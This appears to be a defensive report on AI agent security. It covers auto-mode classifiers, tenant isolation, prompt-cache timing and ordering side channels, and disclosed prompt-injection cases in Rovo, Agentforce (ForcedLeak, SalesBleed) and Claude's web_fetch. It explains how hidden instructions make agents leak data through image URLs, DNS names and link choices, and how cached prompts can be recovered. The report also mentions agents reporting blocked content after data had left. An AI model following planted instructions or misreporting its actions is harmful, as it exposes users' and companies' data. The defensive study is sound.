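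In a separate exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower, but they are closer to what a determined attacker would try.

### The study of human approval

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human review of permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

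Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone would have stopped.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. But Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are surely harmless, but the rate doesn't suggest that users read them closely. Testers also became less careful as they tired, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people may well read a rare request about something they understand. A shop that wants staff to approve large refunds should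 show them the amount and the recipient in plain words.

Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve commands all day, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous ones. The malicious package he described could also get past it, because the classifier reviews a command that looks ordinary, and the harmful code is in what the command downloads.

### What a low rate means under repeated attack

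If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker can send the shop a thousand emails for almost no money, so an attack that succeeds only 0.1% of the time would still have a better than even chance of working at least once.

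Real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.5, where one attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some attacks soon work and others never do, however often the attacker repeats them. In an extreme case, an attack that always works in two scenarios out of a hundred and never in the others has a success rate of 2% after one attempt and still 2% after a thousand.

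When p varies like this between scenarios, using the average p in the formula overstates the danger from repeating the same attack. But it can understate the danger from an attacker who tries different scenarios, finds the two that work and uses only those.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about one in 240. This is the usual 95% upper bound, the value of p at which 720 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.42%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but at 0.42% an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

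This calculation treats all 720 attempts as independent, although each scenario supplied ten of them. If the ten always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 72 separate observations, and solving (1 − p)⁷² = 0.05 gives a bound of 4.1%. The appropriate bound is between these two values. Testing three models doesn't narrow that range much, because all three faced the same scenarios.

Neither bound applies to attacks developed against auto mode itself. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published one on August 26, 2026. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, it worked against Opus 5 in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that such small samples don't give a general success rate. For three successes in five, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%, entirely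 above 4.1%.

Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' zero because Trajectory Labs estimated how often a prepared collection of attacks works, while Rehberger looked for one attack that works. Developers should give more weight to Trajectory Labs' result if they are worried about mass-produced attacks, and to Rehberger's if they expect an attacker to target them specifically.

### Robust models or deterministic controls

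In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage Willison quoted, that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". OpenAI acknowledged that December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. A year after Schneier's statement, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the auto mode announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

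People who rely on robust models can point out that models are improving rapidly and that some jobs have no good alternative. A coding agent has to install packages and run commands that nobody listed in advance, so strict rules would stop it from working. Human approval was supposed to catch the dangerous commands that such rules would have blocked, but in Anthropic's study people missed more than six out of seven. Deterministic controls also fail. Attackers have extracted data through approved domains and image links that the developers thought were safe.

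People who want deterministic controls answer that these failures differ in kind from a model's. Once a developer removes a bad domain from the list, repeating the attack achieves nothing, whereas a model that resists 999 attempts may fail on the next. Rewording a request doesn't get it past a refund limit either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* supports their view, reporting that OpenAI's models had become better at resisting direct injection but that security against indirect injection still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

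The companies disagree less than the slogans suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its browser extension had a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as a meaningful risk. Microsoft uses spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but only as one of several layers, including filters and FIDES, a system that applies fixed rules based on where data came from.

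Suppose strangers make 1,000 independent attempts to trigger a refund from the shop, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. If one success can empty the £50,000 account, the shop has a 63% chance of losing it, for an expected loss of about £31,600. A model ten times as robust would reduce this to about £4,800. If the shop keeps the original model but has its code limit each refund to the £40 price of an order, it can expect one successful attempt and a loss of £40.

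The refund limit gives far more protection for the effort, and it takes a few lines of code. The shop can set one because it can state in advance what a legitimate refund looks like. Nobody can write an equally simple rule for which changes to a program are legitimate, so a coding agent will still depend much more on its model, along with a sandbox that limits what a bad change can reach.

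## Experiments and measurements on leaks between tenants

A permission filter on retrieval, like a refund limit, should work however an attacker words the request. Arceo and Narsing tested one by building it into OGX, an open-source framework for running agents, and comparing it with an unfiltered search.

### Retrieval with and without a filter

The experiment used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents, with some overlap in subject. It varied whether the search checked permissions and whether the agent's loop ran on the server or on the user's computer. Each of the four combinations was tested with 300 questions in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. The experiment also included 90 prompt injections, some of which tried to override the system's instructions or posed as debugging requests. A search counted as a leak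 if it returned any piece of a forbidden document, whether or not the model repeated it.

| Where the loop runs | Permission filter | Leaks from plain questions | Leaks from injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's computer | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| User's computer | Yes | None | None |
| Server | Yes | None | None |

The injections caused leaks less often than the plain questions did, so they don't seem to have tricked the system. Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to ordinary relevance ranking, and an instruction to the model doesn't make a document a better match for the query.

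The zeros are stronger evidence than the zero in 720 attempts on Claude Code's auto mode, because they don't depend on a model's behaviour. Code compares a document's owner with the user's tenant, and repeating the query doesn't change the answer. The guarantee assumes that the login service assigns each user to the right tenant, that documents keep the owner recorded at upload, and that the database applies its filters correctly. Arceo and Narsing also assume that the model may leak anything it reads, so they filter before the code assembles the context. If all these assumptions hold, the zero follows logically, and the experiment mainly confirms that the code does what its designers intended.

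The 98–100% figure also partly reflects the test design, because every probe asked for something that belonged to another tenant. In a separate test with artificial data, in which different tenants' texts were very similar, unfiltered search leaked on 52% of queries. Alder's staff mostly ask about Alder's business, so their leak rate would depend on how closely other shops' documents resemble Alder's.

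Arceo and Narsing excluded attacks by insiders, compromised servers, leaks through timing or caches, and anything the model learned in training. Some of these gaps remain even when tenants share very little. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave each tenant its own copy of the model and its own document store. They ran 55 attack tests on the infrastructure, including some with stolen database credentials and some on shared logs. The design stopped 92% of the attacks, and they attribute the remaining risk to misconfigured credentials and to logging. This was a small test of their own system, but the failures were in places that a retrieval filter doesn't cover.

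### What the filter costs

The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Checking the user's login took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the permission rule took less than 1. A commercial model took three to seven seconds to reply, and a small model on the researchers' own hardware took about 450 milliseconds, so few users would notice the delay.

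Running the loop on the server added about three seconds per request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load. The researchers timed complete answers, and a user who sees the answer appear word by word would wait less for the first word.

In return, the server can enforce the filter. Both filtered versions had no leaks, but a modified program on the user's computer could skip the filter, and the leak rate would return to that in the table's first row. Arceo and Narsing argue this from the design and did not test it with a separate attack.

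Filtering after the search instead of during it caused the largest loss of recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the search's top five results. Recall was 100% with 100 passages in the index, but fell to 10% with 1,000 passages, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000, even though the search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. Nothing leaked at any size, but with 50,000 passages the assistant would hardly ever find its own tenant's answer. Recall stays at 100% with databases that filter during the search. Users see only an assistant that doesn't know things, so a developer might misread the failure and loosen the filter.

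### Leaks between groups inside one tenant

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a leak rate between agents within a single tenant, which is easy to mistake for a rate between tenants. The researchers tested MemClaw, a live memory service that some of them had helped build. They put 24 agents into four groups, and one agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. Every agent then searched for all eight secrets.

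Of the 192 searches, 28 came from agents entitled to the secret and 164 from agents who were not. The service returned the secret in 72 of the 164 unpermitted searches (43.9%) and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones.

At Alder, this would be like a warehouse agent finding a note meant for the accounts department. The result doesn't show whether Birch could find the note. According to the paper, the service rejects requests that cross tenants, but the researchers had only one tenant and couldn't test this.

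Only 20 of the 164 forbidden searches came from an agent in the same group as the secret's owner, so at least 52 of the 72 leaks crossed between groups. In a different test of the same service, agents searched 80 times for facts saved by another group and found none. The leak rate in one set of searches may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even within one product.

The researchers also reported the flaw that let an agent fetch a forbidden record by its ID, and the service fixed it the day after the measurements. When the researchers repeated the test, agents without permission to read other groups' records failed to fetch them in all 36 attempts.

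### Recovering prompts from a shared cache

Permission filters don't protect the prompt cache, where an attacker can learn about another user's text from how the server handles a matching request. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on SGLang, an open-source engine that shares its cache among users. The attack used the order of the replies instead of their speed, because SGLang serves queued requests with the longest cache match first.

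Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered the first three words.

1. The attacker uses a model on their own computer to list likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the", and one very unlikely one, such as "%".
2. They send a batch of requests that all end in "%". This keeps the server busy and puts "Imagine you are %" into the cache.
3. While the others wait, they send one request for each likely word, followed by a second batch ending in "%".
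4. The request ending in "an" matches four words of the victim's prompt, and the "%" requests match four words of the earlier batch, so "an" keeps its place ahead of the second batch. The wrong guesses match only three words and come back last.

The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and starts again. On a server running Llama 2, an older model, Wu and colleagues fully or partly recovered about 95% of prompts without any prior knowledge of them. This took an average of 1,502 to 4,843 guesses per prompt, depending on its type.

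The attack needed far fewer guesses when the attacker knew the template. One template asked for a diet and exercise plan and had blanks for the user's gender, age, weight and height. The attacker filled in all four with 60 guesses. In another case, finding the first part of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without any background and 24 with it.

These counts leave out the "%" requests. Each batch had to exceed the 16 requests the server could process at once, so testing 60 guesses one at a time would need about 2,000 extra requests. Per-user request limits could make this slow or noticeable. The attack also recovered less text once more than 200 simulated users were sending prompts, because new entries pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache.

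Wu and colleagues ran everything on one local server, so the attacker's requests always reached the right cache. A cloud service may send those requests to a different machine, a problem the researchers left to later work.

### An audit of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial APIs for shared caches in September and October 2024. The researchers used a statistical test to compare response times for prompts that could match the cache with times for prompts that could not. By changing which accounts sent the matching prompts, they could tell whether a cache served one user, one organisation or everyone.

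Timing tests detected caching in eight of the services, and seven of these shared the cache among all customers. At least five providers then made changes, so the results are more accurate for 2024 than for today. The tests also showed that outsiders could detect the leak with ordinary accounts. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because network delays can hide a small difference in response time.

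### Gateways that merge their customers

An API gateway, which gives its customers access to models from many providers, can undo a provider's separation between customers. The gateway checks each customer's key, then often forwards the request under its own account, so the provider can't tell the gateway's customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers through OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway. All three shared cached prompts between different OpenRouter accounts by default. The sharing stopped when customers went directly to the provider or had OpenRouter use their own provider keys.

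Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, investigated where the customers' identities get lost. They avoided the noise in response times by reading the number of cached tokens that providers report with each reply. Their test used two accounts, both their own, and four requests. If the accounts belonged to Birch and Alder, the results for OpenAI models through two of the gateways would look like this:

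| Request | Cached tokens, one provider account | Cached tokens, two provider accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Birch sends a long text | 0 | 0 |
| Alder sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Birch sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Alder sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

The second request tests whether Alder can detect Birch's text. The third confirms that the cache was working, since Alder would also get a zero if it were not. The fourth checks that the system does not report a match for everything.

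Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways with two customers sharing a provider account. All five leaked in this way with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although Anthropic caches text only when a request enables caching. None of the five gives each customer a separate provider account by default. Three choose an account separately for each request, so adding accounts spreads each customer's text across more caches.

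Sun and colleagues selected 28 popular models on OpenRouter before they knew any results. They found leaks between accounts on at least one route for 12 of the models. For one model, they found none on the route they tested. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, and the researchers didn't test the other four. The 12 models with leaks accounted for about a third of the traffic to the 28. The share of requests exposed may differ from a third, because they used only one pair of accounts and a model's requests can take several routes.

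The software firm with two hundred shops has the same problem if it sends all their requests through one provider account. Sun and colleagues note that an Anthropic customer can have at most 100 workspaces, too few for one per shop, and that an OpenAI customer can't simply create more organisations. The firm's one advantage over a gateway is that its shops see a chat window and not the count of cached tokens, so they would have to rely on timing. Guesses based on the limited timing data that Sun and colleagues collected were little better than chance.

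### What an attacker must already know

In all these attacks, the attacker's request has to reach the same cache before the entry expires, which can take only a few minutes. It also has to match from the first token, often for at least 1,024 tokens. This sounds like a strong protection, but many applications begin with long public instructions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all of them were long enough. Beyond this, the knowledge required depends on what the attacker wants to find out:

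| What the attacker wants | What they must already have | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone recently sent a certain text | The exact text | Sun and colleagues detected it through all five gateways |
| The details someone entered in a form | The form's wording | Wu and colleagues recovered four details with 60 guesses on a local server |
| Which of a few words comes next | All the text before it and a list of the words | Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in a row through a live gateway |
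| A whole unknown prompt | The way the model splits text into tokens, and the server's queueing rules | Wu and colleagues needed thousands of guesses on a local server |

In the strongest demonstration on a live service, the attack recovered every word of an eight-word secret, but the researchers had made the task easy. They wrote the secret themselves and chose each word from the same list of four, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences.

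Because the attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, Sun and colleagues tested every guess against a second, nearly identical prompt that the victim had never sent. They also repeated the attack without a victim, and the signal disappeared. With these checks, the experiment took 258 requests. They estimate that guessing eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests.

The experiments did not reliably extract arbitrary text from any live service. Some routes report cached tokens only in blocks of 128, so a single correct word usually doesn't change the reported count. In two further live runs, one of the wrong guesses missed the cache, and the method stopped because the guesses could no longer be compared fairly. Confirming that someone has used a known contract is a realistic attack today, but reading a stranger's prompt through a commercial service is much harder. An attacker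 who already has the template needs to guess far less of the prompt.

### Keeping some of the savings

Pennas and colleagues measured how much of the cache's benefit a server can keep when it restricts sharing between users. Compared with a separate cache for each user, their CacheSolidarity system reused up to 70% more cached text and cut response times by up to 30%. On average, its performance was within 5–10% of that of unrestricted sharing.

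The researchers built the workloads for these tests, with ten users sending 100 requests each. When different users' prompts began differently, CacheSolidarity gained almost nothing. The shops' assistant should benefit more because it starts every prompt with the same instructions.

CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of prompts in four collections of real conversations and instructions. Most of the rest contained a secret that an attacker could guess on the first try. The simulated attacker made its guesses with BERT, a small language model from 2018. A current model would probably guess right more often, so the true protection may be lower. Pennas and colleagues recommend fully separate caches for services that need absolute security.

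Sun and colleagues considered a simpler arrangement for operators who know which part of the prompt is public. All customers share the cache for that part, and the operator inserts a secret value for each customer before the first private token so that nobody else can match anything after it. They estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from real conversations, with the public instructions of coding agents placed before them. Dividing the cache after the public part raised the cost by 1.7–2.5%, while separating the cache completely made the cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as high.

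This suits the software firm better than CacheSolidarity, because the firm wrote the common instructions and knows where they end. It also doesn't leave 4% of prompts to a lucky guess. However, providers don't yet offer a field for the secret value with a guarantee that it works as a security boundary. The firm could put the value in the prompt itself, adding about 17 to 24 tokens, but extra text can affect the answers. In tests on small sets of tasks with local models, two versions of the marker reduced correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A trial of 48 requests to a commercial model showed no such problem.

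### Laboratory tests and live services

A laboratory test can identify the cause of a leak because researchers can change one thing at a time. *CacheProbe* couldn't do this on OpenRouter, where switching to a customer's own provider key may also change the request's route and the machines it runs on. Any of these changes could explain why the leak stops.

Sun and colleagues came closer to identifying the cause by sending requests directly to one provider in 15 randomised trials. When two users shared an account and a cache label, one could detect the other's text in all five trials. Detection failed in all five trials with different labels and all five with different accounts. If a change had no effect, the chance of a five-to-none split in either direction would be 2 in 252, or about 0.8%. This was an experiment on a live service, so the two kinds of evidence can overlap when researchers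 control enough of the request.

Local tests can also measure how much effort an attack takes under known conditions. Wu and colleagues knew the server's memory, queueing rules and number of users, and could vary each one. But those conditions may not exist in a commercial service, and their 95% success rate doesn't apply to one.

Measurements of live services show whether a product leaks in actual use, which is what customers care about. The results can go out of date quickly. MemClaw changed within a day, and nobody can now repeat the measurement of the original flaw. The results also apply only to the route tested. Within one gateway program, Sun and colleagues found one path that kept a customer's identity and another that dropped it.

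None of these studies measured how often tenants have stolen data from each other, because the researchers attacked only accounts and data they controlled. The software firm can do the same with two test shops on its own system, and a leak between them would be a better reason to act than any average from other systems. Even if the firm finds no leak, it needs to repeat the test whenever it changes its model, provider or gateway.

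## Reported flaws in deployed products

Security companies run much the same tests as the software firm, but on other companies' products. They open an account, plant an instruction where an outsider could put one, and observe the result. For each report, a developer can ask what the attacker could write, what the model could do, whose data was exposed, which control failed, and what the vendor changed.

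### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its AI assistant, Rovo, works across both and can also read connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that customers can connect more than 50 platforms. In August 2026, two security firms published different ways to make Rovo send a company's data to a stranger.

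PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a ticket-organising guide that contains hidden instructions, then asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of a web address, and opens that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and documents in their web server's log. Rovo's tool for opening web pages did not require human approval, and no code checked whether the model had composed the address. A user who returned to the chat later would see some suggested ticket updates and no trace of the theft.

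An administrator could switch off web search for the whole organisation, and might well have assumed that this cut Rovo off from the web. The switch disabled search but not the tool that opened the results, so the attack still worked. Administrators usually see only the names of settings, not the tools each setting controls, so a developer who offers such a switch should check that it disables every call a reasonable person would expect it to.

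PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News, which compared the two reports, disputes the label because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request. The objection seems right, although both steps are ordinary office work.

The second report, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), describes an attack using a link that opened Atlassian's Rovo chat with a message already entered. Rovo acted on the message without asking the user to confirm it, so anyone who could get an employee to click the link could give Rovo instructions in that employee's session. The attacker didn't need to know where the employee worked, because Atlassian filled in the user's default organisation if the link left it blank.

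Varonis emphasises ResearchAgent, a part of Rovo that browses websites by itself over many steps, as the route for sending data out. The record on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws, describes a simpler route. According to The Hacker News, Rovo found a private key in Confluence, put it into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and requested the image.

The login system would have recorded the message as the employee's own, just as it would with text that a user unknowingly copies from a malicious website. The developer therefore has to consider who could have written the text that arrives by each route into the chat box, including links, browser extensions and other programs. The application could at least hold a message from a link until the user has read it and pressed send.

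In both attacks, Rovo could read only what the victim was allowed to read. This limit reduces the risk to data that few employees can read. Suppose an attacker sends the link to 200 employees, each with an independent 3% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.8% (1 − 0.97²⁰⁰). If Rovo used a single credential that could read everything, that would also be the chance of losing the payroll records. If it uses each employee's own permissions and only ten of the 200 can read payroll, the chance falls to 26%, or to about 6% if only two can.

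Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on July 8, 2026, and the reporter received a $6,000 bounty. PromptArmor reported the file attack on May 23, received a case number, followed up twice, and published on August 5 after hearing nothing more. The Hacker News had found no confirmation of a fix by August 8, and neither report made clear whether the July fix affected the file attack.

Customers can restrict which apps and groups use Rovo, but The Hacker News points out that if a site runs several products from the Jira family, blocking Rovo for one of them leaves Rovo's search and chat available through the others. Varonis recommends disconnecting services that nobody needs and giving Rovo no access to legal, personnel or financial material.

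An earlier Atlassian product had the same kind of weakness as Rovo. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, Willison describes a 2025 attack on Atlassian's MCP server, which let outside AI tools work with the company's products. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee's agent followed them with the employee's privileges. The agent could then write internal data into the same ticket, where the outsider could read it. Blocking web access would not have prevented the leak, because the ticket was meant for replying to the outsider.

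These attacks all exposed data from the victim's own organisation. By contrast, OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) describes someone running code in other tenants' Rovo sessions, but it is a machine-written summary of a Reddit post.

### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records. Its Web-to-Lead form, which companies put on public websites, saves whatever a visitor types as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Companies also use Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, to work with those records. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text for a company's agent to read, without having an account or persuading an employee to open anything.

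In 2025, the security firm Noma used the form for an attack called ForcedLeak. Its researchers put instructions in a lead's description. When an employee asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent answered but also collected other leads' email addresses and sent them out in an image URL. The attack used the expired domain on Salesforce's list of approved image servers. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), saw it as a variant of EchoLeak, an earlier attack on a Microsoft product.

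According to Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce users, Noma made its report on July 28 and the main fix came on September 8. From then on, Salesforce enforced a list called Trusted URLs. Agents could no longer produce or open links to outside domains unless an administrator had approved them, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Administrators had to add every domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service.

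In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had also announced a confirmation step for Agentforce's standard actions. It named eight, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. A list of trusted links does little to prevent misuse of these actions. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, that used planted records to manipulate Salesforce's Einstein assistant. When a sales representative asked a routine question about recent cases, Einstein rerouted customers' contacts through the attacker's domains. The company might not notice until its messages went to the wrong place.

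Zenity returned to the public form in 2026 and found a way past Trusted URLs. It published the attack, SalesBleed, on September 24. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the filter mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so it let through some addresses it should have blocked. The agent could then put data from the company's leads and accounts into an image address.

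Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, adds that the attack used the domain name system, the directory computers consult to find a server. If the stolen text is part of the server's name, the attacker can receive it through the directory query, even if the image never loads. This may explain why, in Antipov's account, Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content when the data had already been sent.

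SalesBleed had two more parts, both involving the chat program Slack. Slack automatically contacts the address in a link to prepare a preview, so data could also leak through links posted there, much as it could through Teams with Copilot Cowork. Agentforce could also reply to Slack discussions without the user's approval and without showing who had started the action. A stranger who filled in a web form could therefore make the company's own agent post a phishing message in Slack to trick employees into giving up passwords or other secrets. Employees wary of outside email would have had little reason to distrust a message from their company's agent.

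Antipov also notes that the malicious lead stayed in the database, so every later question about it could trigger the attack again. Zenity reported the flaws on June 1 and confirmed the link fix in August. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that Zenity confirmed the last fix on September 21, sixteen weeks after reporting the flaws. That fix made Slack posts require the user's approval.

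Salesforce could hardly block strangers' text, since a sales form that rejects it is useless. In both years it fixed the routes by which data could leave. Those fixes were necessary, but the agent's access to data also deserves attention. In Zenity's test, an agent working on a lead could query existing customers' accounts, including deal sizes. Under the intersection rule, the agent would lose that query once it had read the form, because the company using the form would never let an anonymous visitor run it. However, a salesperson could then no longer ask, in the same session, whether the new lead resembles an existing customer.

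Lists of trusted domains also become harder to judge as they grow. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add each outside source they connect, such as Google Docs. Google Docs is reputable, but strangers can have accounts there too. An attacker would still need a page on the service that records or reveals what the agent sends, so the risk depends on the service's features as well as who owns the domain.

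Other reported attacks on Agentforce have used the same route. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry labelled as AI-generated, credits Capsule Security with finding flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers extract data through public forms. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

### Claude's web_fetch tool

Ayush Paul's July 2026 attack on web_fetch, Claude's tool for reading web pages, differed from SalesBleed because the filter worked as intended. Anthropic's rule stopped the model from composing addresses, but the model could still choose among links the attacker had written, and its choices could convey information to the attacker.

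If a page has k links and the attacker sees which one the model opens, the attacker learns up to log₂ k bits. With one link for each letter of the alphabet, that is up to about 4.7 bits per request, so a twelve-letter name takes twelve requests and carries up to about 56 bits. With only two links per page, each request would carry at most one bit, and the same name would take about 60 requests, five for each letter. Limiting the number of links slows this kind of leak but doesn't end it unless the code also limits the number of requests.

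Paul's attack needed no access to Anthropic's systems. The private data came from Claude's memory of the user's earlier conversations, and the attack worked by presenting the letter-by-letter browsing as a way to log in. Willison explains that the site showed the login page only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude. A person who opened the site would have seen something else, so checking it by hand would have given little protection.

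Anthropic said its staff had already found the problem, so it did not pay Paul a bounty. The tool no longer follows links in fetched pages. The model can still choose among search results. Its choices could in principle reveal a little information, but an attacker would first have to get several suitable pages into those results. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which uses stored copies of pages, is stricter.

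Willison also covers two simpler flaws. Notion 3.0, a workspace application with AI agents, had a search tool that accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF could make the agent gather a client list and "search" for a web address that contained the list. Google's Antigravity restricted its browser to a list of approved domains, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone set up a page and record the requests it receives.

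These cases complicate the argument for deterministic controls, because fixing one gap in a rule does not show that the rule has no other gaps. Salesforce replaced a faulty list with a stricter filter, and a year later the filter failed too. Checking that a document's owner matches the user's tenant takes one line of code and is easier to get right than checking where a web address leads. The second check has to parse the address exactly as every browser and chat program will.

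### Leaks between customers without an attacker

Prompt injection played no part in the best-known leak between users of an AI product. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some people saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023), traced the problem to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection returned replies in the order of the requests. If Birch and Alder had been ChatGPT users, the leak would have worked like this:

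1. A server asks the cache for Birch's details, then cancels the request before the reply arrives.
2. The connection returns to the pool with Birch's reply still waiting on it.
3. The server uses that connection to ask for Alder's details and takes the first reply it finds, which is Birch's.
4. Alder sees Birch's details.

The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data, so the server reported an error. Data reached the wrong user only when the types matched. A change OpenAI made that morning sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which made a rare fault much more frequent.

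The bug may have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that far fewer people's details had reached someone else, because that required another user to open a certain account page or receive a misdirected email at the wrong time.

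This bug gave users other people's information directly, without their doing anything wrong, whereas an attacker who measures a shared cache's response times has to infer it. The server had identified each user correctly and requested the right record, so taking identity from the login session would not have prevented the leak. OpenAI fixed the library with its maintainers and added a check that data returned by the cache belongs to the user who requested it. An application that serves several tenants needs this check as well as session-based identity, because a correct request can still return another tenant's data.

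In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to their projects. On June 4 it discovered a bug that could have exposed one customer's information to users of the server at other companies. Asana took the server offline to fix the bug and said about 1,000 customers were affected. Each customer is an organisation, so the number of people whose work was at risk could be much larger.

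Asana's main product already had to keep customers' data separate. Connecting an assistant created a new way to read that data, and the new code had to enforce the separation again. Fetching by ID in MemClaw had the same weakness on a smaller scale. When a developer adds an assistant to an established product, the product's existing protections may not apply to it.

*Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from testing, in which Muse, Meta's personal agent, recited strangers' bank balances during a chat about fishing. A user who receives such a message cannot tell whether a cache, a shared memory or a faulty search mixed up the accounts. The company may also struggle to find out unless it logs the owner of every item that enters the context.

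### Comparing the failures

| Case | What the attacker could write | What the application could do | Data exposed | What failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovo, uploaded file | A document that the user uploads | Search company data and open web addresses | Whatever the user could read | No check on composed addresses | None confirmed by August 8, 2026 |
| Rovo, link | A message in the user's chat | Search company data and browse the web | Whatever the user could read | No confirmation of text from a link | A change on Atlassian's servers |
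| ForcedLeak | A public sales form | Query leads and display images | Leads' contact details | An approved domain that had expired | A corrected list and Trusted URLs |
| SalesBleed | A public sales form | Query records, display images and post in Slack | Leads and customer accounts | The link filter, and no approval for Slack posts | A corrected filter and required approval |
| web_fetch | A website | Read memories and follow links | The user's personal details | A rule that allowed choices among the attacker's links | No following of links in fetched pages |
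| ChatGPT, 2023 | Nothing | Display account information | Other users' chat titles and payment details | No owner check on cached replies | A repaired library and an owner check |
| Asana, 2025 | Nothing | Fetch project data | Other customers' project data | Separation of customers in the new server | A repaired server |

In all five injection cases, the data belonged to the victim or the victim's employer, so even a perfect tenant filter would not have prevented them. A perfect defence against injection would not have protected ChatGPT's users or Asana's customers either. The two kinds of failure need separate tests, which are often the responsibility of different teams.

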